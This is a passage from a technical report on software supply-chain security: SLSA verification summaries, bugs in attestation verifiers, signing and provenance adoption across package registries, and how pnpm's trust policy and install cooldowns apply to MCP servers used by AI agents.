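A company with thousands of computers may not want each of them to collect attestations and maintain expectations. It can have one trusted verifier do the work and sign the result. SLSA calls that signed result a verification summary attestation, or VSA. For the weather server, one might look like this, again with short labels in place of full web addresses:

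```
{
  "subject": [{ "digest": { "sha512": "9f2c41..." } }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA verification summary v1",
  "predicate": {
    "verifier": { "id": "company security checker" },
    "resourceUri": "pkg:npm/harbour-weather-mcp@2.1.0",
    "policy": { "uri": "agent tool policy 4" },
    "verificationResult": "PASSED",
    "verifiedLevels": ["SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_2"]
  }
}
```

A host that relies on this summary must still check seven things. Four resemble the checks on provenance: the signature, the digest, the statement type, and whether the signer is authorized to sign for the named verifier. The host then confirms that `resourceUri` matches the package it requested, that the result is "PASSED", and that the verified level is high enough.

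The `resourceUri` check is easy to overlook. An attacker could publish a harmless-looking package, obtain a genuine VSA for it, and then substitute both for the package the user requested and its VSA. The signature, digest and result would all be correct, and only the package's address would be wrong.

VSAs also help with dependencies, because a summary can count how many dependencies reached each SLSA level. Software vendors can use a VSA to show that a check took place without revealing the details of their build. But the host must trust the verifier completely, because a malicious insider at the verifier could sign a "PASSED" result for anything. The format includes an optional time of verification but no expiry date, so the host has to decide when a summary is too old.

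Tools that issue these summaries differ in what they include. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* describes the output of Macaron, the company's tool for checking packages. In its schema, the subject contains a package address but no digest, and the list of verified levels is empty. A host that strictly followed SLSA's checks could not match such a summary to a downloaded file.

### Verifiers that accepted too much

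A verifier that accepts too much is hard to notice because legitimate packages pass either way. GitHub's command-line verifier used to accept a file if it had any type of valid attestation. A program could therefore pass with only a software bill of materials, which lists its components, and no record of how it was built. In February 2025, GitHub announced that the tool now looks for build provenance by default.

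The same tool had a bug in how it reported failures. When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, and zero means success. GitLab's *CVE-2025-25204* (2025) explains that if a file had an attestation of the wrong type and none of the right type, the tool printed a failure message but could still return zero. An automated system that looked only at the exit code would then have continued. NVD's *CVE-2025-25204 Detail*, the US government's entry on the bug, warns that attackers could use it to get malicious software through such a system. The bug affected versions from 2.49.0 until GitHub fixed it in 2.67.0.

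A different error affected slsa-verifier, a standalone tool from the SLSA project. According to GitLab's *GMS-2023-4063* (2023), version 2.4.0 and earlier failed to check the signature on npm's publish attestation. The advisory uses a real package to show that anyone could change the package's name in its publish attestation to "@attacker/malicious", put the altered record back, and still get "PASSED" from the verifier.

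The tool checked the build provenance correctly, so an attacker could not fake the source or the builder. But someone who controlled what the user downloaded could pass off an authentic old release as a newer one, and the old release might contain a known security flaw that the author had since fixed. The advisory rated the severity as low because the provenance remained sound and the tool's support for npm was still experimental. According to Ecosyste.ms, which collects security advisories for open-source software, version 2.4.1 fixed the problem.

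## Attestations that are published and not checked

The verification bugs in GitHub's and SLSA's tools affected people who had chosen to check their packages, but most people never check them. When a developer installs a package from npm, PyPI, RubyGems (the registry for Ruby) or Maven Central (the main registry for Java), the standard installer downloads the file without checking any attestation published with it. PyPI and Maven Central had already had the same problem with an older kind of signature.

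### PGP signatures on PyPI and Maven Central

Under PGP, a signing system from the 1990s, an author creates a long-lived pair of keys, signs files with the private key, and uploads the public key to a key server where other people can look for it. PyPI accepted PGP signatures but never required them. In March 2018 it removed the parts of its website that encouraged authors to sign, and in May 2023 it dropped support for the signatures. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005.

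Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared these two registries with Docker Hub, which hosts container images, and Hugging Face, which hosts machine-learning models. They selected packages with at least five versions between 2015 and 2023, counted the signatures, and tried to verify them. For PGP, this meant finding each author's public key. Of the eight key servers they tried, only four worked reliably. These are their results for 2023:

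| Registry | Policy on signing | Items signed | Signatures that verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in signing tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Discouraged, then withdrawn in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | None | 0.1% | 23.9% |

The items are files on Maven Central and PyPI, image versions on Docker Hub, and source revisions on Hugging Face. Docker Hub's signing tool does not let authors upload a bad signature, so the researchers counted every signature they found there as valid, which partly explains the perfect score.

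On Maven Central and PyPI, problems with public keys caused more than 99% of the failures. The keys behind 15.0% of Maven Central's signatures had expired, and the researchers could not find the keys for another 7.3%. On PyPI, 23.4% of the keys were missing and 18.5% were revoked. Counting every expired key as a failure is strict, because the key may have been valid when the author signed. But among the Maven Central files whose keys expired, authors signed about one in six after the expiry date, so those signatures were never valid.

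Schorlemmer and colleagues also looked for events that changed how often authors signed. Signing on PyPI fell after the registry stopped encouraging it, and signing on Docker Hub rose after a redesign that showed more information about each image. The SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malware in a software vendor's updates, had no statistically significant effect on signing in any registry they tested. They could not assign authors to registries at random, so other differences between Java and Python developers may explain part of the gap between 97.1% and 0.2%, but the gap is so large that those differences probably don't explain most of it.

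Maven Central's rule got authors to sign their packages, but more than a quarter of the signatures from 2023 failed verification. Maven, the build tool that most Java developers use to download packages, compares checksums by default but checks signatures only if users add a plug-in, so an author could publish with an expired key and not notice. If Maven had refused files with bad signatures, users would probably have complained to the authors within days. Requiring tool authors to publish provenance that hosts don't check would probably have a similar result, with high coverage and many unnoticed faults.

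PyPI's newer attestations avoid much of this. Sigstore's keys exist only briefly, so authors have no keys to lose or renew. PyPI had found that many of its old PGP signatures were impossible to verify. When PyPI (2024) introduced attestations, it began checking each one at upload. Users can therefore expect a PyPI attestation to be sound, but their installers still do not check it.

### What the default installers check

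Linux distributions have long signed packages and checked them at installation, but installers for programming languages mostly do less. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested whether 25 popular package managers would detect a compromised registry putting malicious code into legitimate packages. Fewer than half used a lock file by default to detect altered packages, and only two checked everything they downloaded. Many of the systems had signatures, but the code to verify them was missing, not configured, or not run. The test covered more than attestations, since a digest from a trustworthy source would also have exposed the change.

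#### npm

npm signs every version with the registry's own key and has published provenance since April 2023. `npm install` checks neither. A separate command, `npm audit signatures`, verifies the registry signatures and attestations of packages that are already installed. Someone has to remember to run it, and by then a package may already have run code during installation. The command also does not treat missing provenance as an error.

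This timing is a particular problem for agent tools. The usual launch command for a local MCP server, `npx -y` followed by a package name, downloads the package and starts it in one step, so the audit can't be run before the package starts. pnpm, an alternative installer, can be set to refuse a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one.

#### PyPI

When PyPI introduced attestations in November 2024, Trail of Bits described verification by installers as "notably missing". PEP 740, the Python standard for these attestations, defines how PyPI receives, checks and redistributes them, but not how pip or uv, a newer installer from Astral, should verify them. Trail of Bits was then working on a plug-in system that would let users add verification to pip.

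Two years later, neither pip nor uv appears to check attestations by default. Python's new lock file format can record each package's publisher, but according to *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, neither installer compares that record with the package's attestation before installing. Later releases of pip have focused on other protections. InfoQ (2026) reported that pip 26.1 added cooldowns, which hold back new releases for a set time, and experimental installation from the new lock files. The *Announcement* of pip 26.2 lists among its highlights the option to apply a cutoff date to packages from a lock file, but no attestation check.

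Astral's advice to uv users follows the same pattern. Schütze (2026), in *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks*, recommends exact versions, digests, lock files and cooldowns. An exact version number is not enough, because PyPI lets publishers add files to a release for up to 14 days. A digest recorded in advance solves this problem, because the installer compares it with the download before running anything.

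In November 2026, PyPI (2026) gave each project page a security tab that shows whether its files have provenance. The tab warns if provenance is incomplete or inconsistent, or has changed or disappeared since an earlier release. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) worked with PyPI on the design, and its *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) describes the underlying style guide. The tab should help a developer who is choosing a package by hand, but it does nothing for a host that starts a server with `uvx mcp-server-fetch`, because the host never opens the project page.

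#### RubyGems and Maven Central

Since November 2024, RubyGems has let authors attach Sigstore attestations when they upload a package, called a gem. According to Nesbitt, the RubyGems 4.1 series creates them automatically for gems published from GitHub Actions. The standard `gem install` command can check an older, rarely used kind of signature, but only if the user adds an option. The RubyGems organisation also has an experimental project that appears to add Sigstore checks to installation. In March 2026, Ecosyste.ms listed it with three stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and no changes since December.

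Maven Central still requires PGP signatures and now also accepts Sigstore records, which it stores beside the package. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found Sigstore records for about 0.1% of the Maven Central releases in one set of samples, compared with 5.9% on RubyGems. Gradle, a build tool for Java, can check signing keys, but users have to list the keys they accept.

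### Faults in the RubyGems attestations

In early 2026, RubyGems was serving malformed attestations. A Sigstore record should contain the raw bytes of the signing certificate, encoded once as text, but RubyGems encoded a certificate that was already text. A standard Sigstore verifier could not read the result, so it would have failed on a genuine attestation for a legitimate gem. Anyone could still recover the certificate by removing the extra layer of encoding by hand.

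It is unclear whether RubyGems has fixed this. In October 2026, Nesbitt described the records as Sigstore bundles, the standard format, and mentioned no defect. Santos-Grueiro read certificates from RubyGems attestations that month but did not verify the signatures. Software that tolerated the extra encoding would have produced the same data, so the data doesn't show whether the defect was fixed.

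A more serious bug affected sigstore-ruby, a verifier written in Ruby. MITRE's *CVE-2026-31830* (2026) explains that before version 0.2.3, the tool reported success even when the file's digest did not match the one in the attestation. An attacker could therefore have passed verification by pairing a malicious gem with a genuine attestation for a different file.

If `gem install` had required valid attestations, the encoding error would have blocked every gem with an attestation, and users would have complained to RubyGems on the first day. The bug in sigstore-ruby would not have prompted complaints.

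A mandatory check would require registries to keep attestation uploads working, as an outage at RubyGems in October 2025 also shows. Uploads with attestations began to fail, and the status report *Gem pushes with attestation failing* (2025) advised authors to try again without them. The problem lasted until 27 October, ten days after that advice. The advice was reasonable because no default installer needed the attestations. Under a mandatory check, authors who followed it would have published releases that nobody could install.

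### How many packages have attestations

Published figures for adoption range from 2% to more than 50%. PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of that year's uploads included an attestation. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) examined the latest file of each package on four registries and found attestations for between 2.0% and 6.6%. Santos-Grueiro found much higher rates on npm in a sample of packages that publish regularly.

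| Source | What it counts | Share with attestations |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Uploads to PyPI during 2025 | 17% |
| Solarin and colleagues | Packages on npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io (for the language Rust), by latest file | 2.0–6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Santos-Grueiro | Popular npm packages with at least four releases from April 2024 to September 2026 | 51.4% |
| Santos-Grueiro | Randomly drawn npm packages with at least four releases in that period | 25.9% |

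Most of the difference comes from the denominators. Registries keep old packages indefinitely, and a package last updated in 2019 cannot have an attestation because the feature did not exist then. Solarin and colleagues count such packages. PyPI's figure excludes them because they had no new uploads in 2025, and Santos-Grueiro's excludes them because they have too few recent releases. In one of Santos-Grueiro's samples, only 13.7% of the randomly drawn candidates across five registries had enough releases to qualify.

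PyPI's figure also counts files, not projects, so a project that uploads 200 files in a year has 200 times the weight of one that uploads a single file. Authors published more than 3.9 million files on PyPI in 2025, so 17% is roughly 660,000 files. The crates.io figure from Solarin and colleagues appears to count records of trusted publishing, since that registry does not issue signed attestations as npm does.

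On npm, popular packages are also more likely to have attestations than randomly chosen ones. Santos-Grueiro's samples contained a little over a hundred npm packages in each group, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to be chance. Even popular packages were slow to adopt attestations at first. In November 2024, Trail of Bits found them for only 18 of the 360 most-downloaded packages on PyPI, though about two-thirds of the 360 had not published anything since the feature became available.

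Authors who start providing attestations mostly continue. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, 188 packages had provenance or an attestation on at least one stable release, and 19 of them later had a stable release without one. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that authors who had signed once with PGP also tended to keep signing.

None of these studies measured MCP servers. Most MCP servers are recent because the protocol dates from 2024, so the rates for active packages are probably a better guide than the rates for whole registries. Even so, a host that required provenance would refuse nearly half of the popular npm packages in Santos-Grueiro's samples and about three-quarters of the random ones. If the host also checked dependencies, it would refuse many more servers. For a server that used ten packages, each with an independent 51.4% chance of having provenance, all ten would have it about once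 in 800 cases. The true figure would be higher because one team often maintains several packages, but a strict rule would still reject most servers.

### Why checking lags behind publishing

#### Installers do not know what to expect

For most packages, installers have no independent record of the expected publisher. Often they cannot even start from the author's own claim about the source repository. Solarin and colleagues found that 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry, had no valid repository address. Python's lock files can now store the expected publisher, as Trail of Bits had hoped, but someone still has to make installers use that record and decide what happens on the first installation.

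#### Nobody has settled where the check belongs

In the forum discussion *Ideas for client side package provenance checks*, one participant objected to the plug-in system for pip, arguing that plug-ins would be harder to specify than a built-in check would be to maintain. Other installers, such as uv, would need a common interface to call the same plug-ins, and each would have to stop when it met a feature it did not support. The participant preferred to have experts maintain the code inside pip, or to add the necessary functions to Python itself. A built-in check would protect everyone who uses pip, not only those who install a plug-in, but it would also make pip's volunteers responsible for security code that can block installations everywhere.

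Nesbitt notes that PEP 740 allows authors to add attestations to a PyPI file after uploading it. This further complicates the design, because an installer that finds no attestation cannot safely cache that result.

#### Attestations cost authors time

Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, which found that the main obstacles to adoption were complex implementation and unclear communication. Authors may also have to change how they release software. PyPI accepts trusted publishing from only a few services, including GitHub Actions and GitLab, so someone who builds on a laptop must first move their releases to one of them.

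PyPI reduced this effort by making attestations automatic for projects that already published through GitHub's standard workflow. Trail of Bits counted 19,578 projects with trusted publishing in November 2024, and PyPI reported more than 50,000 by the end of 2025. Projects had their own reasons to switch to trusted publishing, such as no longer having to store an upload password, and most got attestations as a side effect. This suggests that registries can raise coverage without persuading each author that provenance is worthwhile. It also fits the PGP record, where the registry's policy affected signing but news of attacks did not.

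#### The benefit is hard to see

In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) describes several conversations with people who ask what a signature adds when the connection to the registry is already encrypted and the lock file already contains a digest. On an ordinary day, a signature adds very little besides extra configuration. It becomes useful when an attacker breaks into a build server or replaces a package, and most projects go years without knowing of such an attack.

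An installer that enforced the check would immediately cause failed installations and complaints, while the attacks it prevented would mostly go unnoticed.

### The Ultralytics attack and the value of unchecked attestations

Published attestations may still be useful if installers ignore them. Trail of Bits was right that attestations "have defensive properties only insofar as they're actually verified". In the same article, it predicted that they would also help people who investigate attacks, and the first good test of that prediction came within a month.

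In December 2024, an attacker targeted Ultralytics, which publishes a popular Python library for computer vision. The attacker proposed a change to the project on GitHub from a branch whose name appeared to contain commands, and got malicious code into the project's release workflow. The workflow then published two malicious versions, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, with valid attestations. Later, the attacker published two more, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, directly to PyPI without attestations, using a stolen upload token that the project had not revoked.

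Nesbitt explains that this difference let investigators tell the two routes apart. The attestations on the first pair identified the source and build that had produced the files, so investigators could search both for the malicious code. The second pair had no attestations, which showed that those files had not come through the usual workflow and suggested a stolen credential. The project needed to know about both routes because it had to repair the workflow to close one and revoke the token to close the other.

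None of this protected people who had already installed the malicious versions. An installer that required an attestation from the project's usual workflow would have refused 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. It would still have accepted 8.3.41, 8.3.42 and the malicious TanStack releases.

A missing attestation is informative only if the project normally provides one. In March 2026, an attacker uploaded malicious versions of litellm, a Python library for calling language models, directly to PyPI. According to Santos-Grueiro, the project had no attestations before the attack and adopted them afterwards. Investigators could learn nothing from the missing attestations on the malicious versions, since the genuine ones had none either.

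Investigators also need to work quickly, because build services delete their logs after a limited time. And the commit in an attestation may not contain all the code in the package. Solarin and colleagues examined 134 packages that they could not rebuild exactly from the recorded source, and identified 185 causes of the mismatches. In 38 cases, the release workflow had changed the source before building. In 28, it had generated files that were not in the repository, and in 11 the recorded commit was not the one that had produced the package. These problems are less common among packages overall, since the sample included only failed rebuilds. But an investigator who finds nothing suspicious in the recorded commit still has to examine the workflow and the package.

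## What happened when a package manager refused releases with weaker evidence

pnpm is one of the few package managers that can act on publishing evidence. Since November 2025, its users have been able to turn on a rule that stops an installation if a release has weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. pnpm needs no list of expected publishers for this, because the package's own history sets the standard. Santos-Grueiro measured how often the rule blocks legitimate software and which past attacks it would have caught.

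### The attack on axios

The rule targets attacks like the one in March 2026 on axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. An attacker posing as a company's founder invited the lead maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date and installed the supposed update, which gave the attacker remote access to the machine. The attacker then had the credentials for the npm account, according to the maintainer's post-mortem, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*.

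At 00:21 UTC on 31 March, the attacker published version 1.14.1 of axios, which has more than 100 million downloads a week. About 40 minutes later, the attacker published 0.30.4, on an older line of releases that some projects still use. *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) reports that 1.14.1 had the same source code as 1.14.0. The only meaningful change was a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, whose install script downloaded malware. The attacker also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and used it to delete users' reports of the attack. Another maintainer noticed but lacked the permissions to lock the attacker out, and had to contact npm directly. npm removed both releases about three hours after the first one appeared.

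The difference between the releases was visible in npm's public records. They list GitHub Actions, as a trusted publisher, as the uploader of 1.14.0. For 1.14.1, they list the maintainer's personal account, with a new email address and no trusted publisher. The project had set up trusted publishing for its 1.x releases but still kept a long-lived upload token for 0.x, and SecurityWeek reported that the attacker published with such a token.

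### How pnpm compares releases

Kochan, in *pnpm 10.21*, introduced the setting, called `trustPolicy: no-downgrade`, as a way to avoid releases that may be compromised. In version 10, pnpm applies it to each package it installs, including dependencies:

1. pnpm chooses a version that satisfies the request.
2. It ranks that version by the evidence in the registry's records. A trusted publisher ranks highest, then provenance, then no evidence.
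3. It finds the highest rank among all versions published earlier. It goes by publication date and ignores the version numbers.
4. If the chosen version ranks lower, pnpm stops the whole installation with an error.

pnpm would have refused Axios 1.14.1 because that release had no evidence and followed releases from a trusted publisher. It would also have refused 0.30.4, because the newer 1.x releases count as part of the history.

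The rule is a coarse form of trust on first use. It checks whether a release has evidence of a certain kind, but not whether that evidence points to the same repository as before. It works even the first time a user installs a package, because pnpm reads the package's history from the registry. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, adopted a similar ranking but compares each release with the user's lock file. A host that starts MCP servers without a lock file would get no protection from Deno's version.

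pnpm's developers have changed the rule several times:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 10.22 | Users can exempt a package, or exact versions of it |
| 10.24 | Prereleases no longer count in the history of a stable release |
| 10.27 | Users can set an age cutoff, so that pnpm skips the check for older releases |
| 11.1.3 | pnpm also checks versions that are already in the lock file |
| 11.3 | Users can turn off that lock file check |
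| 11.4 | A trusted publisher counts only if the release also has provenance |
| 11.5 | Staged publishing, in which a maintainer approves the release with a second factor, ranks highest |
| 11.28 and 12.7 | If the newest suitable version fails, pnpm looks for an older one that passes |

pnpm 10 kept installing a locked version even if the policy would have refused it. The lock file check closed that gap. pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings* advises projects to leave the check on if outsiders can edit the lock file, because a contributor could add an entry under a weaker policy.

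The policy is still off by default in pnpm. aube, another package manager for JavaScript, has it on by default.

### Which installations failed

On 27 September 2026, Santos-Grueiro tried to resolve the latest version of 1,997 npm packages using pnpm 10.29.3 with the policy on. Of these, 1,000 were the most downloaded packages on npm. The other 997 were a random sample of the 10,000 most recently updated packages, and 28.4% of that sample had no downloads in the previous month. Nobody has run this test on MCP servers, but the recently updated group probably resembles them more closely.

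The policy blocked 16 of the popular packages (1.6%) and 76 of the recently updated ones (7.6%). Nearly all of the blocked packages installed normally without the policy. A second random sample taken a week later had a failure rate of 9.2%.

Most of the failures were caused by a dependency, not the package itself. The 92 failures came from 34 blocked releases, and version 6.3.1 of semver caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. semver is a small library for comparing version numbers, with about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023, its maintainers fixed a security flaw in version 7.5.2 and published the fix with provenance. In July, a maintainer applied the same fix to the older 6.x line and published it by hand as 6.3.1, without provenance. pnpm therefore refuses 6.3.1 as a "possible package takeover", even though it contains the security fix.

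The failure rate for popular packages is uncertain because it depends so much on one release. Santos-Grueiro's 95% interval runs from 0.0% to 4.5%, compared with 4.1% to 11.7% for recently updated packages. The rate also depends on which version people request. For 460 of the popular packages, the latest version was not the most downloaded one, and when Santos-Grueiro requested the most downloaded versions instead, 27 installations failed.

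Users have mostly worked around the problem with exemptions. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned the policy on, and 994 of them exempted semver 6.3.1 by name. That exemption is sensible because it covers a single release that somebody can review. Another 290 repositories exempted whole packages, which is riskier. The policy also blocks axios 0.30.3, a legitimate release that the maintainers published by hand. A user who exempted all of axios to get that release would have let in the attacker's 0.30.4.

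aube handles exemptions centrally. aube's *Trust policy downgrades* lists 12 packages, including semver, that are exempt for every user because their legitimate releases have failed the check. The list appears to cover every version of these packages. One of them is eslint-config-prettier, which an attacker compromised in 2025, and in Santos-Grueiro's tests the policy would have caught all four of the malicious releases. aube's developers acknowledge that these exemptions weaken protection for everyone who uses the tool.

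### Why an easier rule lets attacks through

A pnpm user who ran into the semver problem suggested comparing releases only within the same major version. semver 6.3.1 would then pass, because no earlier 6.x release had provenance. A pnpm maintainer replied that someone with a stolen token can publish under any major version. The axios attacker later did this with 0.30.4, which the suggested rule would have let through.

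An age cutoff costs less. The table compares the options on the same packages and on the 17 malicious releases that the full policy would have flagged:

| Rule | Popular packages that fail (of 1,000) | Recently updated packages that fail (of 997) | Malicious releases still flagged (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 16 | 76 | 17 |
| Separate history for each line | At least 2 | At least 31 | 14 |
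| Full history, skipping releases over 30 days old | 0 | 19 | 16 |
| Full history, skipping releases over 7 days old | 0 | 12 | 16 |

The cutoff works because the releases that get popular packages blocked are old, while registries usually remove malicious releases within days. But pnpm can still block a new security fix in the days when users need it most. In April 2026, the maintainers of uuid, a library for generating identifiers, fixed a flaw in three older release lines on the same day. They published two of the fixes through their trusted publisher and the third, 13.0.1, by hand. pnpm blocked only 13.0.1. Five days later, the maintainers republished it through the trusted publisher as 13.0.2, which pnpm accepted.

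Newer versions of pnpm blocked almost as much. With default settings, version 12.9.1 failed to install 15 popular packages and 58 recently updated ones. It installed another 13 packages by choosing an older version of a dependency. If the blocked release was a security fix, this may leave the user with the vulnerable version.

The extra rank for staged publishing caused some new failures. If a maintainer approves one release through staged publishing and then publishes the next through the usual trusted publisher, pnpm treats the second release as a downgrade. Of the seven recently updated packages that passed under version 10 and failed under version 12, three failed for this reason. Another two failed because a release with no evidence followed a staged one. The numbers are small, but any ranking would have this problem, because each new rank adds another way for legitimate releases to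 fail.

### A host with 30 tools

Suppose a host installs 30 tools, each from its own npm package. If each package independently had a 1.6% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.984³⁰, or about 38%. At 7.6%, it would be 1 − 0.924³⁰, or about 91%. On average, the host would lose 0.5 tools at the lower rate and 2.3 at the higher one.

The averages hold however the failures are related, but the 38% and 91% figures assume that failures are independent, and they aren't, because packages share dependencies. semver 6.3.1 alone caused 29 of the 92 failures across both groups. When failures cluster like this, more hosts have none and a few lose several tools at once. In the most extreme case, all 30 tools depend on the same releases, so the chance of any failure is only 1.6%, but a failure stops every tool. MCP servers written in JavaScript may be closer to this case,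 since many of them use the same MCP library. If pnpm refused a release of that library, most of a user's local servers could fail together.

Clustered failures are also easier to fix. Exempting semver 6.3.1 could leave as few as 2 of the 1,000 popular packages failing, which would lower the chance of at least one failure among 30 independent tools from 38% to about 6%. Somebody would still have to review the release and decide it was safe. A company's security team could do that once for all its employees, but someone using an agent at home would probably turn the policy off.

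### Which attacks the policy could catch

A release can only be a downgrade if an earlier release had evidence. Santos-Grueiro went through every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 1,654 established packages that attackers had compromised. Only 289 (17.5%) had provenance or a trusted publisher before the attack, so the policy could not have helped the rest.

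The 17.5% is a rough figure, with a 95% interval from 6.5% to 43.9%. Some attacks were worms that spread through hundreds of packages, so the 1,654 packages come from only 33 separate incidents. Two campaigns account for about half of the packages with earlier evidence, and without them the share falls to 9.3%. The share should rise as more projects adopt provenance, but the policy will then also block more legitimate releases.

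Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used a maintainer's stolen token or account, from eslint-scope in 2018 to axios in 2026. The attacks involved 41 malicious releases of 15 packages. The registries had deleted these releases, so the reconstruction relied on advisories and post-mortems, and some details are inferences. The policy would have flagged 17 of the 41 releases, from five attacks: axios, nx, @rspack/core, eslint-config-prettier and Ultralytics. Ultralytics is on PyPI, which pnpm did not cover in these tests, so Santos-Grueiro applied an equivalent rule. In the other seven attacks, the packages had no earlier evidence to compare the malicious releases with.

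Even the 17 are a best case, because these attackers had little reason to avoid a policy that hardly anyone used. Santos-Grueiro estimates that they could have got 15 of the releases past it with the access they already had. Thirteen of the 15 followed releases that had provenance but no trusted publisher. For these, the attacker could have published the malicious package with genuine provenance from their own GitHub repository, and pnpm would have accepted it because it doesn't check the repository. The other two were the axios releases, where the attacker controlled the npm account and could have registered a different trusted publisher.

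The policy also misses attackers who take over a project's own release workflow, and the advisories included 119 malicious versions of this kind.

#### Comparing identities

A stricter rule would apply trust on first use to the signer's identity. This is difficult because the identity in a Sigstore certificate includes the branch or tag the workflow ran from, so a project that builds each release from a new tag has a new identity every time. When Santos-Grueiro compared the full identity across 165 packages with at least two signed releases, 75.8% of the packages triggered at least one alert.

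Leaving out the branch or tag reduced this to 13.9%, but it also discards useful information, because some projects use separate branches for separate release lines. Santos-Grueiro recommends requiring the same repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and still comparing branches for projects that release from maintenance branches. GitHub's verifier already ignores the branch and tag by default, so users of existing tools would see far fewer alerts than one would expect from the 75.8% figure.

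None of the 41 malicious releases had a Sigstore signature, so a rule that only compares signatures would have missed them all unless it also rejected unsigned releases. Rejecting unsigned releases would also block semver 6.3.1, as pnpm does. Comparing npm account names works no better, because an attacker who steals an account publishes under the maintainer's name. Also comparing the account's email address would have exposed both axios releases, but only because the attacker had changed the address.

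### Waiting a day

A cooldown refuses releases that are too new, regardless of their evidence. In the 12 attacks Santos-Grueiro studied, the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases, more than twice as many as pnpm's policy. The policy would have flagged the other five, so the two together would have stopped all 41, as long as the attackers added no evidence.

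The wider set of advisories is less encouraging. The last column below shows how many of 4,229 malicious npm versions had a public advisory within the same time:

| Cooldown | Malicious releases kept out (of 41) | Malicious versions with an advisory by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 | 90% |

Advisories often come out after npm has removed a release, so the last column understates the protection. But both columns include only malware that somebody found. William Woodruff reached a similar result when he examined ten well-known attacks. Eight had a window of less than a week, and a 14-day cooldown would have prevented all but one of the ten. InfoQ's *Pip 26.1 Ships Dependency Cooldowns and Experimental Lockfile Support* contrasts these with a backdoor in WordPress plug-ins that stayed dormant for eight months, so no practical cooldown would have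 stopped it.

Cooldowns therefore depend on someone else finding the malware. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* acknowledges this and names four security companies that usually detect malicious packages early. These companies scan new releases themselves, so detection doesn't require early users to be compromised first. For axios, the first reports came within about 40 minutes. A little-known MCP server may get much less attention, and a backdoor that only copies emails, like the one in postmark-mcp, looks more like normal behaviour than a script that downloads malware does. A day without reports is therefore weak evidence that such a tool is safe.

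Cooldowns also delay security fixes. pip's developers suggest using a separate tool to find urgent fixes that the cooldown is holding back. Some tools exempt these fixes automatically. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, has waited three days by default since July 2026 but still proposes security updates immediately.

Since version 11, pnpm has had a one-day cooldown by default, and Deno has had one since version 2.9. Socket (2026) reported in February that npm had added a cooldown setting, but according to Stephane Robert's blog it is off by default. Someone who starts an MCP server with `npx` therefore gets no delay unless they set one.

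pnpm's default is also weaker than it looks. If every suitable version is less than a day old, pnpm installs one anyway. An attacker who published a brand-new malicious server this morning could still reach users this afternoon. When users set the cooldown themselves, pnpm treats it as strict and refuses.

Of 588 repositories with both a cooldown and an age cutoff, 157 set the cutoff no longer than the cooldown, so the evidence check applies only to packages that the user exempted from the cooldown. With both at one day, for example, pnpm holds back anything newer than a day and skips the evidence check for anything older.

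### GitHub's new defaults

GitHub, which owns npm, made several changes in 2026 that would have hindered the axios attacker. The most disruptive came in July with npm 12, which no longer runs install scripts from dependencies unless the project allows them, as GitHub (2026) had announced in June. The rule also covers packages that compile native code during installation, so some legitimate packages stop working until a developer approves them. The Hacker News (2026) reported that, by default, npm 12 also no longer fetches dependencies from Git repositories and other web addresses.

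No code in axios used plain-crypto-js, so the install script was the malware's only way to run, and npm 12 would have stopped it. The attacker could have adapted by putting the malicious code in axios itself. The change helps less with agent tools, because the host downloads an MCP server in order to run it. The backdoor in postmark-mcp ran as part of the server's normal operation, so it needed no install script.

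Since June, npm has also made important accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code for two-factor authentication. The axios attacker changed the email address. If the freeze had existed in March and covered that account, the attacker would have had to keep the old address or wait three days and risk being noticed.

Staged publishing, generally available since May, adds a human approval step. According to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), an uploaded package waits in a queue and can't be installed until a maintainer approves it. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) notes that the approval requires two-factor authentication. A stolen upload token alone is therefore not enough to release a package. Staged publishing might not have protected axios, though, because the attacker controlled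 the maintainer's computer and took over the account even though two-factor authentication was on.

npm also lets a package refuse uploads made with tokens. Santos-Grueiro found that this setting would have blocked the 20 malicious releases that attackers published with only a stolen token, but none of the 21 that came from a stolen account.

### Delays or signatures

Many commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, disliked GitHub's reliance on delays. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* summarises the discussion. One commenter argued that three days is too short for an account freeze, because maintainers travel and fall ill, and suggested 30. Another proposed basing the length on data about how long maintainers take to respond to an attack.

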